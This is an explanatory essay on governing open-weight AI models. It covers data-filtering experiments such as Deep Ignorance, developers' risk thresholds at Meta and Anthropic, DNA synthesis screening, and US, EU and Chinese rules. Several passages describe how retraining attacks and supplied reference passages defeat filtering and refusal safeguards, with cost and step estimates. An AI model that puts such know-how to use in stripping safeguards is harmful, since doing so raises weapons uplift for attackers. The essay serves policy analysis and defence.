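The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) rates training data curation and audits in which testers have full access to the model as the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models. The best-known public experiment on data curation is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats.

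A keyword list flagged documents containing two or more suspicious terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. The strictest filter discarded all of them. A milder one, used in the last stage of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier that could restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

The filtered models then answered questions about harmless facts that stand in for knowledge of bioweapons. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline, which partly addresses Karnofsky's worry about collateral damage.

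O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on the material that had been filtered out. Safeguards that developers add after the main training typically fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

This is not much in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that someone with suitable data could undo the safeguard for less than $100.

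The data would cost more. Researchers spent over $200,000 making the dataset used in the attack and its accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues think a comparable dataset could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert help. That would use up most of the $50,000 budget Karnofsky assumes for a novice, who has no expert to ask. But if one skilled group shared its retrained copy, everyone else could use it without paying for the data.

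The filtered models still did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search engine could look up much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search unaided, which limits how much the model adds. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous material, blocked the use of such passages, but no combination of defences held when attackers both retrained the model and supplied the passages. The models were also small, had no training as chat assistants, and faced only multiple-choice questions. These conditions are very different from those of a large model guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

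Newer results are mixed. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. Filtering worked better on larger models, but retraining restored the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 for the largest. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge while training a 1-billion-parameter model. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore that knowledge as after filtering alone. Twenty times $80 is still only $1,600, but the two experiments used different kinds of model, so the costs may not carry over.

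People who want stricter limits doubt that built-in protections work. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that guardrails based on further training offer open models "little to no defense". That is true of refusal training. Filtering the training data does better, and Greenblatt guesses that filtering or thorough unlearning might cut the bioweapons risk to a half or a third. But filtering would not reliably stop a determined attacker, so it doesn't meet Karnofsky's condition. It is better used before the test. A developer can filter the data, have a capable team try to retrain the finished model, and see which side of the threshold the result falls on.

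### Defences outside the model

Withholding weights has drawbacks that tiered access and filtering reduce but don't eliminate. Research like the *Deep Ignorance* experiment needs models whose internals outsiders can examine, which is why O'Brien and colleagues published theirs. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Aird and Levermore also list outside oversight and decentralised control as advantages of openness. If every model above the threshold stays closed, a few companies decide who may use the most capable AI and for what. Özcan and colleagues accept that a strict policy could leave "most of the world without access" to some models.

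Withholding weights also achieves less over time. Karnofsky expects any given capability to get cheaper to produce, so more developers will reach it, including some that never made a commitment. This is a good reason to strengthen society's defences as well as control the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad portfolio of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component", which they think must become central. They are writing about AI in general, but the argument also applies to open weights. For example, a DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the buyer whether the advice came from a published model, a stolen one or a human expert.

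The stricter camp replies that such defences must be working before release. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening of DNA orders and customers could remove most of the risk from amateurs, but in 2025 he wrote that "we don't have these biodefense measures in place".

The United States has since made some progress. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring everyone who receives federal funding for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. New machines must block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

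The main gap in the rules, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, is that they don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, 2026). Karnofsky's novice, spending his own money, would be free to look for a supplier that serves only private customers and has no duty to screen. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

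Biosecurity experts see other gaps in the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the policy but worries about orders too short to require screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it does not cover machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. Drew Endy of Stanford calls mandatory screening real progress but doubts that the agency in charge will have enough funding.

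The targets set by people working on DNA synthesis screening show how much remains to be done. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hope that by 2030 more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent of providers will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Up to one company in five might still not screen, so they also want to keep attackers from finding out which ones. Other countries have their own initiatives, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that American market rules may lead foreign suppliers to screen too, but model weights reach every country on the day they are published.

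A developer could write these outside defences into its commitment. It would hold back a model that had crossed the weapons threshold until, for example, every DNA supplier selling to American customers had to screen, then test again whether a novice with the model could still succeed. This would give open developers a route to publication and a reason to lobby for screening, as Greenblatt already asks companies that release such models to do. But open developers would have to wait for Congress and suppliers abroad to act, while closed developers can install their own filters. DNA screening also doesn't address the danger from models that can hack or automate AI research.

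## Whether developers and governments keep to the thresholds

In 2024 Karnofsky expected if-then commitments to become more binding in stages. Companies would begin with voluntary promises, which they could write quickly and correct as they learned. Outside auditors would then check whether the companies kept them, and governments could eventually turn the parts that worked into regulation, which would also bind companies that had promised nothing. In the meantime, if a careful developer held back, a less careful one might go ahead anyway, leaving the public no safer. Karnofsky therefore accepted that a commitment might include an escape clause letting a developer proceed if its rivals weren't taking similar precautions.

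An escape clause makes a commitment easier to adopt, but it lets the developer that wants to proceed judge whether its rivals have behaved badly enough to justify proceeding.

### Meta rewrites its thresholds

Meta is the main test case for open weights, because it had a history of publishing strong models and a written policy on when it would stop. In its first framework, Meta (2025) sorted models into three levels of risk. Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model, defined as one that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe, in a way Meta could not prevent. It would not release a high-risk model, which would give "significant uplift" towards such a scenario without making it possible, until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. It could release moderate-risk models.

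Few models would uniquely enable a catastrophe, because a model fails that test if a rival's model gives the same help. The 2025 framework also let Meta reconsider a critical rating. Meta would look for remaining barriers to the catastrophe and, if it found any, add new scenarios to the framework and rate the model again. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the commitment as "very high-level" and said the hacking thresholds seemed very high. One of them required a model to break into a fully patched corporate network without human help.

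Meta replaced this policy in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under the new framework, a model is high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the release could be "a material factor" in it. The hacking threshold now assumes a target with security typical of its kind, not the best available. Both changes make the thresholds easier to cross, which supports Meta's claim that the new version "strengthens the standards and safeguards".

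The consequences are now softer. "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The second change is smaller than it looks, because the old policy also allowed release once safeguards had reduced the risk. Still, the company used to withhold a high-risk model by default and now plans to release it with protections.

Meta's 2026 rules for open weights are demanding on paper. Before publishing a model, Meta has to train it in the dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do, and has to assume that attackers can retrain it, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The rules are less clear about the baseline. They count a catastrophe only if people could not cause it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so Meta should not be able to justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to other companies' models. But Meta defines an uplift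 study as a comparison with people who already have "existing AI models", so the baseline would still rise as those models improve.

### Muse Spark, closed and then open

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in the same month. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Meta gave the first rating as a precaution, because its tests could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one of its scenarios. The safeguards included refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Meta did not test what hostile retraining could do, because users would not have the weights, so the lower rating applies only to the closed product.

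Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the practical obstacles to making and using such weapons. On the chemical tests, Muse Spark scored 67 and the best open model scored 53. On the biological tests, Muse Spark scored 50 and the same open model scored 56. Both scored 92 on carrying out an operation. So people could already download a model that did about as well, on some of the tests closest to the real danger, as one that Meta considered too risky to offer without safeguards.

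The high rating would have been a good reason to keep the weights closed, but Meta's public explanations have been more general. In *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". When Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder model closed in October 2026, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Performance is not a safety threshold, and a company may also keep its best model closed for commercial reasons, so the closed launch of Muse Spark is weak evidence that the threshold affected Meta's decision. Whatever Meta's reason, the launch had a downside for the public. *Life After Llama* describes the concern it caused among developers who had built projects on Meta's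 earlier open models.

In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) extended the finding to hacking. Meta could not rule out that version 1.1, without safeguards, was high risk in either hacking or chemical and biological weapons. A month later, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), the company released a family of small open models and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States should respond to Chinese open models by making better ones, not by restricting access to them. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". On that view, withholding weights is a safety risk because it concentrates power.

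Meta kept the promise on 15 October, as it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers, so its users don't need a cloud company that might notice abuse. Meta wrote that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

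The announcement doesn't explain how 1.2 passed when Meta had been unable to clear its predecessor without safeguards. Better tests may have shown that the model was less dangerous than Meta had feared. Meta may have concluded that the new safety training would survive retraining, which would be surprising because people have easily removed such training from other models. Or the thresholds may have changed again, since Meta now calls its policy the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Whether Meta kept its commitment depends heavily on which explanation is right.

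The timing of the report is a problem even if Meta's judgement was right. The April framework requires a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which does not have to mean before it. The full report for Muse Spark Open was due after the weights were released, too late for anyone to act on a mistake.

Meta has not committed to making every model open-weight. In September it had not decided whether to publish the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

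### Anthropic's retreat from acting alone

Anthropic had gone further than most companies in promising to hold back models that lacked specified protections. The February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves several old requirements into the second group. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on its models' risks and more outside review.

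Karnofsky led the revision, and his reasons amount to a criticism of the form of commitment he had promoted. If crossing a threshold would hurt a company, its staff are under pressure to conclude that a model is still below it, or that the protections are good enough. Some of the required protections were also out of reach. For example, a single company may be unable to build, in the time available, security strong enough to stop the most capable states. Finally, if Anthropic halted development alone, its rivals would continue, so it would lose its influence over the field without making the world much safer.

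Critics argued that Anthropic had won trust by promising to pause, then dropped the promise as its models approached the point where it might have to pause. Karnofsky, who had been pressing for the change for about a year, replied that the policy had always allowed for revision and had warned that Anthropic might abandon key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression that it could not change its commitments.

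His reply fairly answers the charge of breaking a promise, since anyone could read the escape clause. But it doesn't help anyone who was relying on the commitment. The clause released Anthropic because of competition, which was the main reason to want a binding promise.

### Whether the same reasons excuse an open release

Karnofsky was writing about a company that might have to stop developing AI. An open developer that crosses a threshold can comply more easily, by keeping the weights private and selling access, as Meta did with the first Muse Spark. It still earns revenue and can train the next model. It also has little excuse for claiming that the required protections are unattainable, since any developer can withhold its weights.

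The pressure to declare a model safe does carry over, and it may be stronger for some companies. Two months before Meta announced that 1.2 had passed, it had publicly promised to release the weights. A company in that position must break a promise to developers if the model fails its tests, and its own executives decide whether it has failed. Under the April framework, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk make that decision.

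A developer's strongest excuse for releasing a model that crosses a threshold is that a rival has already published an equally capable one, because withholding the model then prevents little harm. An escape clause limited to this case would do little damage. A clause that also applied when a developer expected a rival to publish would be much worse, because two developers could each cite the other's expected release and both publish models that neither would have published first.

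### How much time withholding buys

The value of holding back a leading model depends on how soon someone else publishes one that is equally capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

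OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest closed models, in mid-November 2026. If the lags hold, an open model would match its general ability around mid-February 2027 and its hacking ability between mid-May and mid-June. These dates are rough. The gap in one dangerous skill can be larger or smaller than the gap in average benchmark scores, as the two estimates suggest, and the lag may change if Chinese developers gain or lose access to advanced chips.

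Even a delay of a few months can be worthwhile. If Greenblatt's uncertain estimate of 100,000 extra deaths a year is right, a three-month delay would prevent about 25,000 deaths, provided that no other developer released an equally capable open model sooner. Software makers could also use the closed model during the delay to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers had an open one.

But some of the tests take longer than open models take to catch up. At the current lag, an open model could match the models used in the laboratory trial of novices well before the trial's results were published. NTIA's "policymaking runway" is now about three months for general ability and six for hacking, and Congress rarely passes a law that quickly.

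By Raschka's figures, the best American open model in December was about three months behind the best Chinese one, so an American company that withheld a model at Ergo's level would prevent very little unless its model had a dangerous ability that the Chinese one lacked. This supports Zuckerberg's complaint about restricting only American models, but it doesn't show that publishing is safe. It also makes Chinese developers' commitments matter more than Meta's.

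### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

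METR's 2025 survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered twelve companies that had released such policies, none of them Chinese. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate domestic commitments in December 2024. These cover topics such as safety testing, data security and transparency, but do not specify a capability at which a company would withhold a model's weights.

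Capability thresholds have support in China. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI helped write, offers a method but doesn't commit Z.AI to holding back any particular model. American developers don't yet have a Chinese promise that would make it safe for them to delay a release.

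### What the laws require of open releases

The European Union has the broadest law. Its AI Act exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but The Next Web notes that the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. To qualify, a model must also have a licence that does not limit commercial use or the number of users. Muse Spark Open has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", so it would probably not qualify even if it were not in the systemic-risk category.

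The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. It doesn't name any capability that would make publishing the weights illegal. A code of practice explains how to comply, but Meta declined to sign it. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a serious power over closed models, but it is weak once thousands of people have copied the weights.

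California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to Karnofsky's plan. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so open developers have the same duties as closed ones. The state can therefore enforce thresholds that developers set voluntarily. If Meta published a model that its own framework required it to withhold, the state could seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

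SB 53 penalizes a developer for ignoring its own policy, but the developer still chooses the threshold and can change it, including by weakening it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed both Meta's revision and Anthropic's.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and takes a similar approach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million. California uses the same revenue cutoff for its main duties, so a smaller company could publish the weights of an equally dangerous model without having to write a threshold.
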